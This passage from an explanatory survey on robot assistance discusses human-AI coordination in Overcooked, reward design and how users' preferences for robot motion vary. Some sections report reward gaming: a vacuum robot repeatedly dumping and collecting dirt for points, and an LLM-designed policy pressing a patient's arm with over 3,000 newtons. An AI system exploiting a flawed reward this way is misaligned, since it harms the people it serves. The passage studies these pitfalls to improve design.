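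Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people each play with one type of agent for 400 timesteps in every kitchen. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, its advantage was significant over the agents trained with copies of themselves (p = 0.01) and over those trained in a population (p < 0.01). These results exclude 41 games, many by people who mainly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over agents trained with copies of themselves was just short of significant (p = 0.06).

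In Coordination Ring, the agents that had never trained with a human model usually expected everyone to go in one particular direction, clockwise or counterclockwise. They kept colliding with people until the person gave way, much like the pair with the box at the pillar. But agents that trained with a competent human model from the start often let it do most of the cooking, so the researchers usually had them practise with copies of themselves first. The game's score does not discourage an agent from leaving the work to its partner, whereas the term −λ‖u_h‖² in the arm's reward penalises a robot that does so.

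Practice with a human model might help an agent just by exposing it to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but later work shows that limited exposure accounts for much of the problem. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately and then paired them with one another. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, an agent averaged 214 points with its usual partner and 96 with a stranger. When practice games started from positions that had come up in games between strangers, the score with a stranger rose to 198, although each agent still practised only with itself. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, it rose from 59 to 140. Gessler and colleagues concluded that Overcooked mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar positions.

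An exact solution to an MDP has an action for every state, so failures in unfamiliar positions come from the solution method, not the model of the person. This weakens but doesn't eliminate the case that Overcooked agents fail because they lack information about people. Carroll and colleagues' planner could compute an action for any position and still did badly with the stand-in. Even after the extra practice, the agents in Coordination Ring scored 71 fewer points with a stranger than with their usual partner.

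Experiments with people also suggest that conventions matter. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring. Only the agent trained on deliberately varied conventions beat the average score of 3.25 with an expert human partner. Of the 5,000 positions that agent encountered with people, 2,349 matched one particular convention with a probability above 50%.

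*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varied the training environments rather than the partners. The first experiment used a simple game in which two players have to stand on different goal squares, with two equally good ways to divide them. Agents trained with copies of themselves on one fixed board did badly with unfamiliar partners. An agent trained on many random boards scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for perfect responses to a partner. In Overcooked, the same kind of training gave higher scores with people than training with a population of partners in one kitchen.

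Varied surroundings are not always enough. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a game in which both players must go to the same one of two goals. With new partners and new goal positions, agents trained only on varied surroundings scored about half as much as agents also trained with varied partners. In a second test, 73 people played Overcooked with six kinds of agent. The agent trained on both kinds of variety scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptive. It also inferred its partner's skill during the game. With a skilled partner, it would put an onion in the nearest pot and rely on them to add the next. With a weaker partner, it tended to complete a soup in another pot itself. A soup earned the same score with either partner, but the best action depended on the partner's skill, which was hidden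 from the agent.

People are still harder to work with than other agents. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports generally lower scores with 40 human players than between agents, and attributes this to people's varied experience with the game.

Some failures in Overcooked may instead occur because the person does not share the official objective. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. An agent trained to maximise the score was mistaken about θ and kept adding onions, which turned the person's soups into mixed ones worth nothing.

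### Mechanics, sensors and a constant objective

The reduction also assumes that the robot knows its mechanics. If the probabilities of the next states are fixed but unknown, the robot still faces an MDP, but it has to learn the transitions by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning. If the robot carries a load that varies from trip to trip and can't weigh it, the load is a hidden part of the state, and the problem becomes a POMDP.

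The state must also include everything the reward depends on. One of the features is the cup's distance from the person's body, so the state must include the person's position. The arm can measure its own joints, but a sensor has to measure where the person is. The model must also include a rule for how the person moves, even if they never touch the arm.

Finally, Losey and colleagues' transition rule keeps θ constant. If θ changed on a schedule that the robot knew, adding time to the state would be enough to keep the problem an ordinary Markov decision process. If only the person knew about the change, θ would be hidden again.

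### A checklist for the modeller

| Condition to check | Problem if it fails |
|---|---|
| The robot has the person's true θ, which stays constant during the task. | A POMDP with θ hidden |
| The state includes everything that affects the reward or the next state, and the robot can measure it. | A POMDP with a hidden physical state, such as the person's position |
| The robot knows the probability of each next state, given both torques. | Reinforcement learning with unknown transitions |
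| The model says how the person chooses u_h, or chooses it for them. | An incomplete model, with no defined transitions or expected reward |
| If the model sets u_h to zero, the arm can do the task alone and the person will let it. | A plan that ignores likely interventions or needs help that never comes |
| If the model uses a fixed human policy, that policy is accurate and stays the same when the robot's policy changes. | A plan made for the wrong person, or a game if the person adapts to the robot |
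| The person's actions depend only on the state and the robot's action. | A POMDP with hidden trust, skill or willingness to adapt, even with θ known |
| If the model plans for both, there is one best joint plan, a shared convention, or time for one side to follow the other. | A coordination problem, in which the joint MDP overstates the value |

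## Testing whether one person's objective can be written down in advance

The first condition on the checklist was that the robot has the person's true θ. The empirical half of Bajcsy and colleagues' claim is about whether anybody can meet this condition. The easiest case to test is one user with one task, such as the owner of the fragile mug. This sets aside the further difficulty that people differ from one another and change over time. A designer could try to supply the owner's θ by writing the weights by hand, training a detector of task success, or asking the owner.

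### Writing the weights by hand

A standard textbook example is a vacuum robot whose designer wants a clean floor and gives it 1 point for each pile of dirt it collects. Suppose the room has one pile, the robot has ten steps, and collecting and dumping each take one step. A robot that collects the pile and stops gets 1 point. A robot that repeatedly dumps the pile and collects it again gets 5. A better planner wouldn't help, because dumping is part of the optimal policy for the reward as written.

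The designer cared about a state, a clean floor, but rewarded an event. If the reward is instead 1 point for every step that ends with a clean floor, collecting the pile and leaving it alone earns 10 points and the dumping routine earns 5. A designer could easily make the same mistake with the mug. If the reward each time the mug is lowered is larger than the penalty for raising and lowering it again, the best policy is to keep moving it up and down.

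In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how often experts make errors like this. They recruited 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, and gave each an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps, and its goal was to avoid hunger for as many of them as possible. It was hungry unless it had just eaten, couldn't eat while thirsty, and had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. The participants chose the learning algorithm and its settings and wrote the reward, which was only four numbers.

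| State of the agent | A reward that works | One expert's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The expert gave the best state the highest reward and the worst state the lowest, but the optimal policy for these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent gets 0.3 for most steps there, while walking to the food risks a period of thirst at −1 per step. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants chose rewards by ranking how good each state is, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

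53% of the rewards failed to encode the task. The failures were hard to spot in easy conditions, because 83% of the rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. The researchers had told these designers exactly what the objective was, whereas someone writing weights for the mug's owner also has to find out what the owner wants.

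Two later experiments come closer to that situation. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of grid but asked 11 practitioners only to choose between ready-made rewards. The practitioners had to pick the reward that better fitted a ranking of 12 example runs, which stood in for a domain expert's preferences. In 65% of cases they picked the reward that trained better agents, and 55% of the practitioners did no better than chance.

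They did much better, at 93%, when they also had a score for how well each reward matched the ranking. To compute it, take every pair of runs that the expert has compared, and count the pairs on which the reward agrees with the expert (P) and disagrees (Q). If there are no ties, the score is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

which is 1 for full agreement and −1 for full disagreement. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a car. A safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, which seems cautious enough. But a car that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward favours driving over staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. With these four options there are six pairs, and the reward gets one wrong, for a score of 0.67. To get it right, the designer would have to put the crash below −90, and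 few people would arrive at that number by thinking about how bad a crash is.

In the other experiment, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. One of the researchers played the domain expert and compared pairs of video clips, and the practitioners saw 15 of these comparisons. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the target pad 20% of the time when practitioners worked without the agreement score and 63% of the time when they had it. The groups were very small, with five people working without the score and six with it. The reported standard error for the group of five was 20 points, which is possible with a mean of 20% only if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. Even with the score, practitioners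 adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

Experts usually design reward functions by trial and error. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight driving publications whose authors described their process.

*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It varied the reward weights in simulations of a person's arm doing pointing and tracking tasks, and a fairly wide range of them worked. With no effort term in the reward, the weight on distance could vary by three orders of magnitude with hardly any effect. In the three-step mug problem, too, every θ above 0.5 gives the same policy. So a designer only needs a θ that leads to the same motion as the exact one. The choice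 of weights matters more when features compete. In the simulated arm tasks, too large a weight on effort made the arm fail, and the mug's owner has to trade height against directness on every trip.

Having an AI model write the reward does not solve the problem either. Language models now write reward code that usually scores far better than code written by people. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots. One of the resulting policies, for a robot that scratches a patient's itch, reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. On walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 learned policies passed the 75% mark, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The methods had become much better at finding rewards that led to high scores,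 but the scores still left out things people care about.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. This approach fits the grid experiment well, where most rewards were fine for the easy layouts. It also drops the assumption being tested, because a robot that treats the written weights as evidence no longer knows θ.

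### Training a detector of success

A designer can avoid weights by rewarding only the result. The reward is 1 when a classifier trained on examples detects that the task is done, and 0 otherwise. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) uses this kind of reward to train a robot arm to insert a peg, a memory module, a test fixture and a metal bar that carries electrical power. The classifier's output is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 whenever it exceeds 0.85. After training, the arm succeeded in 98 to 100% of its attempts, depending on the task.

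PAKT even involves physical interaction of the kind discussed here. When the arm goes wrong, an operator holds down a button to pause the policy and guides the arm by hand, and the system stores the guided motion as training data. But the reward comes from the classifier, so the guidance helps the robot find a way to get the part into its slot without changing what counts as doing it well.

That reward is probably fine for a memory module, since the factory mostly wants the module in its slot. But it leaves out the whole disagreement between the robot and its owner over the mug. The high path and the low path both end with the mug on the table, so both earn 1, although under the owner's weights in the earlier example they were worth 0.34 and 0.82 per step.

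When two paths earn the same reward at the end, a discount factor below 1 usually breaks the tie in favour of the quicker one. The direct route was the high one, so the owner of the fragile mug gets the objective of the person in a hurry, although nobody chose it for them. The results for PAKT include a similar case. On the peg task, the new system and the older one it was compared with both succeeded every time, but one took 2.17 seconds on average and the other 3.88. The success rate doesn't measure speed or how hard the arm pressed.

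*When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) goes further in separating a person's corrections from the objective. A human operator adjusts a robot's motion with a handheld controller. The system learns from this when to make adjustments and in which directions to try them, but task reward alone determines the final adjustment. On three precise stacking and insertion tasks, the original policy succeeded in 12 of 36 trials, a version that imitated the operator's adjustments in 11, and the reward-driven version in 27. Not copying the adjustments was right if they were only rough attempts to complete the task. But if the operator was also expressing a preference about how to do it, the method would have discarded that preference without any effect on the success rate.

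Training a new classifier for every task is tedious, and researchers have recently been building general-purpose reward models that take a video and a written instruction. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two and compared 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes. Each model scored the episodes from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and the best was off by 0.665 points on average. They then used the best model to train a real robot arm. The arm's success rate at putting a toy monkey on a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when a person gave the rewards. Its success rate at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% with a person's rewards.

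These results are useful, but the scores measure how far the final state satisfies the instruction. In the training data, Lee and colleagues gave the top score to every original demonstration from one large collection because each completed the task, whatever its style. Other recent work has similar aims. *RoboJev* (2026) trains an open success detector on labels of success and failure. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, describes tests on unseen tasks, new camera views, different robot bodies and failed attempts. All of this work tests whether a model measures progress properly, not whether it can distinguish a motion that one particular user would like from one that they would correct.

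The closest thing to such a check tests policies rather than reward models. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 312 simulated tasks that scores completing the task separately from satisfying a preference. In one task, the robot puts a mug on a table, and the preference might be to keep away from part of the table, leave the handle facing outward, or protect the surface by using a coaster. None of the 16 earlier manipulation benchmarks the paper compares measured preference. The new benchmark covers only preferences that the researchers chose and that can be put into words and scored automatically, so it doesn't test whether a robot has a real person's θ.

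A success detector that leaves out the person's preference is harder to catch than one that rewards an unfinished task, because the success rate stays high. The sign of this omission is a user who keeps pushing the mug down on trips that the detector scores as perfect.

### Asking the person

If the owner knows what they want, the obvious approach is to ask them. *TacStyle* (2026) does this for robots with a sense of touch. It separates the task, such as pushing a door, from the style θ, such as slow or forceful, and adapts the robot's style to users' requests in words.

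People can describe some of how they want a robot to move. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) includes free-text answers about a robot working near a hot stove or with sharp utensils. Many people gave a direction, saying that the robot's hand should be further from a hotter stove. Some gave a threshold, such as half the width of the countertop, and one didn't care where the hand was outside a circle around the stove. Another wanted more distance from a hotter stove except when the robot was holding a spatula.

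A designer can do a lot with these answers, but none of them is a weight. Let d be the distance from the stove. A reward of w·d, with some weight w, keeps growing as the hand moves away, so the robot may take a long detour for the sake of distance that the person doesn't care about. The person with the circle needs something like

w · min(d, d₀)

where d₀ is the radius. Their answer helps with the shape of the feature and might supply d₀, but it says nothing about w, which sets how much longer a path they would accept in order to stay outside the circle. The exception for the spatula needs a further feature.

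The designer could ask the owner for w directly, for example by asking how many extra seconds they would accept to have the mug carried ten centimetres lower. Most people could give a number, but they have probably never had to make that trade, and the question doesn't show them the motion their number would produce. If the robot moves according to their answer and they still reach for its arm, that is the clearest sign that the answer was wrong.

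More specific questions help. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people guided a robot arm by hand to repair an incorrect reward. Their demonstrations repaired it better when the robot first explained which feature was in question, and workload did not differ significantly. They were showing the robot what to do about a feature, which is easier than assigning it a number.

It is also possible to ask only for comparisons. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes methods that take a user's rankings of robot behaviours and update a probability distribution over the weights by Bayes' rule. The arithmetic behind this is simple if the answers are reliable. Preferring path A to path B means that

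θ · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

The low path scores 0.9 for closeness to the table and 0.5 for directness, while the high path scores 0.2 and 0.9. If the two weights add up to 1, someone who prefers the low path must put a weight above about 0.36 on closeness. That one answer rules out more than a third of the possible weights without the person having to give a number. More comparisons narrow the range further.

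### Does the person know θ?

Losey and colleagues' statement that only the person knows θ is an idealisation. Someone who has never watched a robot carry their mug may have no view on how high the robot should carry it. They may form one while watching the first trip, and that view may depend on how fast the trip is. Until they form a view, θ doesn't exist, so it can't be hidden in their head.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* offers a little evidence that people's opinions about how to do a task are less settled than their opinions about whether it is done. Two people rated videos of robots for completion and for naturalness, meaning whether the robot did the task the way the rater expected. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. They were also often unsure of their own judgments, so their disagreement may not be only a difference in taste.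 On a set of simulated assistance tasks, they reported high confidence in only 47% of their naturalness ratings. The sample is small, both raters helped write the paper, and some of their doubt must come from judging things like contact force on video.

A good reply to the objection is that people can recognise a bad motion without being able to state any weights. The person who pushed the mug down saw it up in the air and didn't like it, without first working out that closeness to the table deserved a weight of 0.8. θ is a useful model as long as some set of weights fits the person's judgments, even if the person doesn't know them.

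Comparisons can also show when no θ exists. Suppose someone prefers path A to B, B to C, and C to A. The model would then require

θ · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)), θ · (Φ(B) − Φ(C)) and θ · (Φ(C) − Φ(A))

all to be positive. But they add up to zero, so this is impossible for any weights, and adding features wouldn't help. An occasional circle of this kind may be a slip. If the same person keeps producing them, their preferences are unsettled, and neither a designer nor a learning robot has a fixed objective to find.

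The reply therefore supports treating pushes as evidence about θ, since a push requires only that the person recognises a bad motion. But it doesn't help anyone write θ down before the robot moves, because the person judges the motion when they see or feel it.

### A test with the arm

This suggests a practical test in which a designer writes the weights by whichever method seems best, the arm carries out the motions that are optimal under them, and the user pushes the arm whenever they like. If the weights are right, the user may still push by accident or out of nervousness, but these pushes should have no consistent direction that a change in the weights would explain.

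Suppose the user corrects the mug's height on ten trips and pushes it down on nine of them. If up and down were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 2% of the time, so the written weight on height is probably too low. Some features need more care because they shift the same way whatever the person wants. For example, any departure from the shortest path makes the path longer, so a longer path doesn't show that the person likes long paths.

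The designer should also check whether the planner found the best route, since planners sometimes miss it. To do this, the designer scores both the planned path and the corrected one with the written weights. If those weights are 0.3 for closeness and 0.7 for directness, the high path scores 0.69 and the low path 0.62. A push from the high path to the low one reduces the written reward, so the error is in the weights or the features rather than the planner. If the corrected path had scored higher, the push would have revealed a planning error and given no evidence against the weights.

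The choice of trips matters because most of the rewards in the grid experiment would have passed a test with food and water close together. Trips that look easy can reveal more than trips that look hard. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a simulated self-driving car that crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, a scene that a simple measure of difficulty would have missed. To vary the mug trips, the designer might move the cabinet, put a laptop on the table, or have the owner stand on the other side.

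Finding no systematic corrections is weaker evidence than finding some. Pushing takes effort, so a user will put up with a motion that is only slightly wrong. In the three-step example a push carried a penalty of 0.2, so a user who weighs effort the same way wouldn't correct a path that was worse by 0.1. Some preferences also can't be expressed by pushing. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, give the example of wanting a cup kept away from a laptop when both are on the table, so moving the arm changes nothing.

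They also point out that one push changes many features at once. Dragging the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens the path and alters the arm's posture. Their solution is to replay the same motion while the person moves the objects, so that only the moved object can explain the change. In a simulated scene with a cup beside the laptop, none of their models could identify the laptop as the object that mattered from robot corrections alone, but one could do so from edits to the scene. They generated all the corrections themselves, so it is unknown how ordinary users would respond to this method. In the test with the mug, scene edits and a few side-by-side comparisons would reveal some of what pushing misses.

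If systematic corrections remain, the designer can reasonably adjust the weights and try again, but the new weights must be tested on new trips, because weights tuned until the user stops pushing on ten particular trips may fit only those ten. In the grid experiment, 15 of 22 participants settled on a reward that did clearly worse with at least one standard learning algorithm than another reward they had already tried. Even if the adjusted weights pass on new trips, the designer inferred them from the user's pushes rather than writing them in advance. In the hidden-objective version of the problem, the robot makes that inference.

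## Measuring how objectives differ between users, tasks and days

Weights that suit the owner of the fragile mug may be wrong for the next person who uses the arm. Losey and colleagues state that objectives differ between users, tasks and days, but they offer no data for this, and their experiments could not have supplied any. In both user studies, with 10 and 12 participants, they chose θ themselves and demonstrated the motion it implied, because they could not observe what each participant wanted.

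The studies therefore show that an arm can recover an objective that researchers have asked people to hold. They don't show how much people's own objectives vary or whether a weighted sum of the researchers' features could describe them. People's pushes on the arm might also be less clear when nobody has demonstrated the objective to them. In the first study, participants rated the learning robot 5.1 out of 7 for understanding how they wanted the task done, compared with 1.7 for impedance control, but the researchers had told them which objective to hold.

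### What one factory setting loses

Suppose a manufacturer ships every arm with the same setting for the three-step mug task. Lowering the mug at once involves three low steps and one change of height, so the total reward is 2.5 for a user with θ = +1, who wants the mug low, and −3.5 for a user with θ = −1. Keeping the mug high gives a total reward of 0 for both users.

If 90% of users want the mug low, always lowering it gives an average reward of 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 3.5 = 1.9. An arm given each user's θ would average 2.25. The difference of 0.35 comes entirely from the 10% of users who don't want the mug low, each of whom loses 3.5 on every trip. If only half of users want the mug low, always lowering it averages −0.5, so the best fixed setting is to keep it high, which gives 0. An arm given each user's θ would average 1.25.

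If a share p of users want the mug low, a robot that always lowers it earns 6p − 3.5. This is better than always keeping it high when p is above 7/12, or about 58%. The loss from a fixed setting is largest at that share, at 1.46 per trip.

When different values of θ lead to the same best motion, the robot can use any one of them without performing worse. To judge a factory setting, a designer therefore needs to know whether people's best motions differ, and how much people mind getting the motion that is best for someone else.

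### Differences between users

Some of the larger samples come from household tidying. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, had 63 people arrange the same objects in images of a kitchen and a living room. To compare two people's layouts, they divided the number of placements the layouts shared by the number of distinct placements across both. The average was 0.27 (0.33 in the kitchen and 0.22 in the living room). At that average, two people placing ten objects each would agree on about four.

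Fashae and colleagues model preferences much as Losey and colleagues do, with a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Two of the four features are how easily people can reach the things they often use and how well related things stay together. One participant's questionnaire answers gave these features weights of 0.40 and 0.18 in the kitchen, while another's gave 0.21 and 0.30. The researchers chose these two participants as contrasting examples, so the gap between them isn't typical.

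Different layouts don't always mean different objectives, because people may not care where some things go. Someone might insist on keeping the mugs together but use the left and right shelves interchangeably. Similarly, a user with θ = 1/6 in the three-step task is indifferent between the two heights, since both earn 0. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) collected 432 arrangements, six from each of 72 people. When they compared some of the fridge arrangements with ones generated from fixed rules, the real people varied more from one another and were less consistent with themselves.

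People also agree more about some objects than others. *Housekeep* (2022) asked 372 people where household objects belong and found fair to moderate agreement for about 90% of the data. Agreement was low for fruit, medicines and packaged food.

*Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (2015) comes closest to measuring the loss from a factory setting. Fifteen people sorted 17 groceries onto up to six shelves. Four people used four shelves, three used five and eight used all six. Predictions based on the average ratings of all earlier users misplaced between 36% and 54% of the objects, depending on how many objects there were to sort.

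Tidying is about where things end up, but a person who pushes a robot arm often cares about how it moves. Evidence from exoskeletons, which are powered frames worn on the body, is closer to this case. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let 11 people adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton until the assistance felt right. The preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5% of a stride.

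Some of that spread may be imprecision, since a person who repeated the tuning might choose a slightly different setting. Shifting a timing by up to 8% of a stride also had no significant effect on the energy the exoskeleton saved, although people may have been choosing for comfort instead. One of the four timings varied much less than the others, and Schäfer and colleagues suggest that future systems could fix it or narrow its range. A designer could treat θ the same way and personalise only the weights that really differ between people.

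An expert's choice isn't a reliable substitute for the user's own. In *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists*, the prosthetists preferred an artificial ankle 26% stiffer on average than the wearers did. The difference was 40 to 50% for some wearers and hardly anything for others, so correcting every expert's setting by the average difference would leave many wearers with the wrong stiffness.

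In the pilot study *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, healthy people tried personalised, standard and random walking patterns in an exoskeleton and rated them all about the same. This is some evidence against personalising at all, but the study may have personalised the patterns using the wrong information. It derived each personalised pattern from body measurements, demographic data and walking speed, without asking people what they preferred. In another experiment, with ankle exoskeletons, height and weight had no effect on the settings that people chose.

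Users also differ in what they can physically do, which is easy to mistake for a difference in θ. *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots* (2023) found that no single interface configuration satisfied everyone, but one participant avoided a control mode because he couldn't operate it with his head-controlled switches. Similarly, someone too weak to push a robot arm down may leave a mug higher than they want it.

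### Differences between tasks

Testing whether objectives change from task to task requires the same people to do more than one task. *WAFFLE* (2025) had diners rank three ways for a feeding robot to time its bites, both when eating alone and in company. The method using wearable sensors got 87% of first-place votes when people ate alone and 67% in company. Waiting for the diner to open their mouth was the least popular method, especially in company, where diners said it disrupted the conversation. The drop for the wearable sensors is weaker evidence of changed preferences, because *WAFFLE* attributes it to the small number of trials and the variability of conversation.

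*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer effect of the situation. Six blind people walked through a museum with a guide robot that could ask bystanders to move. The participants increasingly let the robot ask in noisy or crowded places, but continued to handle these encounters themselves in quiet ones.

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, stored preferences as defaults with exceptions to capture this kind of variation. For instance, the robot might keep a medium distance in general and a larger one when approaching the person's side. Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal and commented in their own words, and a language model converted the comments into this form. The participants took about six minutes to give this feedback. Comparing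 every pair of options would have required 153 comparisons, and they completed only about 41 in half an hour.

None of these studies had the same person choose a height and speed for a full cup and then for an empty one. Most people would presumably want the full cup carried more slowly, but whether θ has then changed depends on the features. If the reward penalises speed v by w·v², the same person needs a larger w for the full cup. If it uses

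(w₀ + w₁m)·v²

where m is the amount of liquid, the same two weights cover both cups. The robot can weigh the cup, so m is a measured part of the state.

Adding a feature this way also lets the robot apply what it learns from one cup to another. It doesn't help when the robot can't measure the reason for the difference. For example, someone might want extra care because the coffee is for a guest, and the model then needs a separate adjustment for that task.

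The opposite problem arises when one set of weights has to cover a combination of features. Shankar and colleagues describe a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a fast, silent robot because it might startle them. With separate weights for speed and silence, a robot would choose the combination this person dislikes. The person's objective stays the same across situations, but the model needs another feature to represent it.

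### Differences between days

Evidence that objectives change from day to day is limited. Hata and colleagues held three sessions over three weeks, and their participants went from trying out the robot's functions to using them purposefully. But people who learn that bystanders move when the robot asks have a reason to use that function more, even if their objective hasn't changed.

Experience raises the same difficulty in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (Ingraham, Remy and Rouse, 2022), the ankle experiment mentioned above. According to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022), first-time users came to prefer more assistance as the experiment went on, and experienced users preferred much more than first-time users did. This is good evidence that preferences drift as people get used to a robot. However,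 the robot couldn't use a person's experience to predict a preference that went up one day and down the next.

Studies in people's homes would be the natural place to look, but *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that relatively few robots have gone into homes for repeated use. Those that have done so mostly provide information about other things:

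| Study | Repeated use | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) | 428 feeding attempts over 22 days by one of the researchers, plus sessions in one user's home | Successes and failures of feeding |
| *Independence in the Home* (2023) | A week with one user | Ratings of robot control and workload |
| FEAST, as described in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) | Five days in the home with two users | Meals with a robot that users could adjust by speech or text |
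| Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* | Three visits to a realistic home setting | A plan, without results so far |

Moorman and colleagues plan to record physical demonstrations on each visit, which could in principle reveal changes in θ, but the tasks mostly differ between visits. The first two visits share only a warm-up task, stacking plastic food boxes.

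In a more direct test, people already used to an arm would choose how high it carries a mug on the same trip, twice a day for a couple of weeks. One person's two choices on the same day differ only because of noise, so half of their average squared difference estimates the noise variance. The same calculation for one person's choices on different days estimates the noise variance plus the day-to-day variance, so subtracting the first estimate from the second gives the day-to-day variance.

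*Validation of a modified visual analogue scale to measure user-perceived comfort* did roughly the first half of this test. People rated about ten exoskeleton settings twice each, in about 20 trials of three minutes, to check whether their answers matched. The analysis assumed that their sense of comfort stayed constant. The pilot study of walking patterns gives a reason to doubt this because participants generally found the last pattern they tried more comfortable than the first, whichever pattern it was. Varying the order of the paths would stop such an effect from always favouring the same one.

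### Putting the variation into a model

A designer who expects variation can write θ as a sum:

θ = μ + a(user) + c(task) + d(user, day)

Here μ is the population average, a is how far this user's weights lie from that average, c is an adjustment for the task, and d is how far the user's weights today differ from their own usual weights. Each term contains one number per feature. For example, if the average weight on closeness to the table is 0.5, the mug's owner adds 0.3, an empty mug subtracts 0.2, and a hurried morning subtracts 0.1, then today's weight is 0.5. If one person treats an empty mug very differently than other people do, the model also needs a term for that combination of user and task.

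Fashae and colleagues fitted a related model to people's satisfaction with their layouts, with terms for the room and task and one for each participant. Depending on the version of the model, the participant term accounted for 66 to 71% of the variation that the other terms left unexplained. Someone who gives every layout a high score also gets a large participant term, so these percentages don't measure how much objectives vary.

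A new user starts with a = 0, which amounts to the factory setting. How quickly the robot should move away from that depends on how much people differ. Suppose the robot gets one noisy estimate of the user's weight per day, and that the differences between people and the daily noise both follow bell curves. After n days with an average estimate of ȳ, the best estimate of the user's term is

a = (ȳ − μ) · V_user / (V_user + V_noise/n)

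where V_user is the variance between people and V_noise is the variance of a single day's estimate, which includes the day term. If the two variances are equal, the robot should move halfway to the new estimate after one day and 80% of the way after four. If people hardly differ, it should stay close to the factory setting for much longer.

Losey and colleagues' method starts each task with a bell-shaped prior centered on an initial estimate of θ. In their experiments this estimate was deliberately wrong, but in a home it could be the user's stored weights, learned in earlier tasks. The method treats θ as constant within a task, so it allows for drift only between tasks.

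The robot should store its estimate of the user's term, the uncertainty in that estimate, and any exceptions for particular tasks. It should reset the day term to zero overnight. If the user's preferences may drift slowly, the robot should widen its uncertainty about the user's term each day, so that new pushes change the estimate more after a month's absence.

*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) classifies robots by how often they update: never, once after a session, after each episode or at every step. It also describes mixtures, such as a robot that adjusts its grip continuously but updates its path-planning map only at the end of the day. The mug robot could likewise update the day term during a trip and the stored user term in the evening.

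Resetting too much also has a disadvantage. Dallas and colleagues reviewed 20 papers and found that people use a robot's behaviour to infer what it has learned. If a robot never updates, people may keep adapting their teaching without any lasting effect. If an arm stays low after a push but starts high again the next morning, its owner could reasonably feel that the correction was wasted.

Stored preferences seem to help. *My House, My Rules*, a 2021 study of tidying preferences, trained a model on 67 users and then worked out the preferences of 8 others from a few scenes each had arranged. In *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025), 60 people used a website to tell a simulated feeding robot their preferences during five successive meals, and the robot predicted their choices more accurately as the meals went on.

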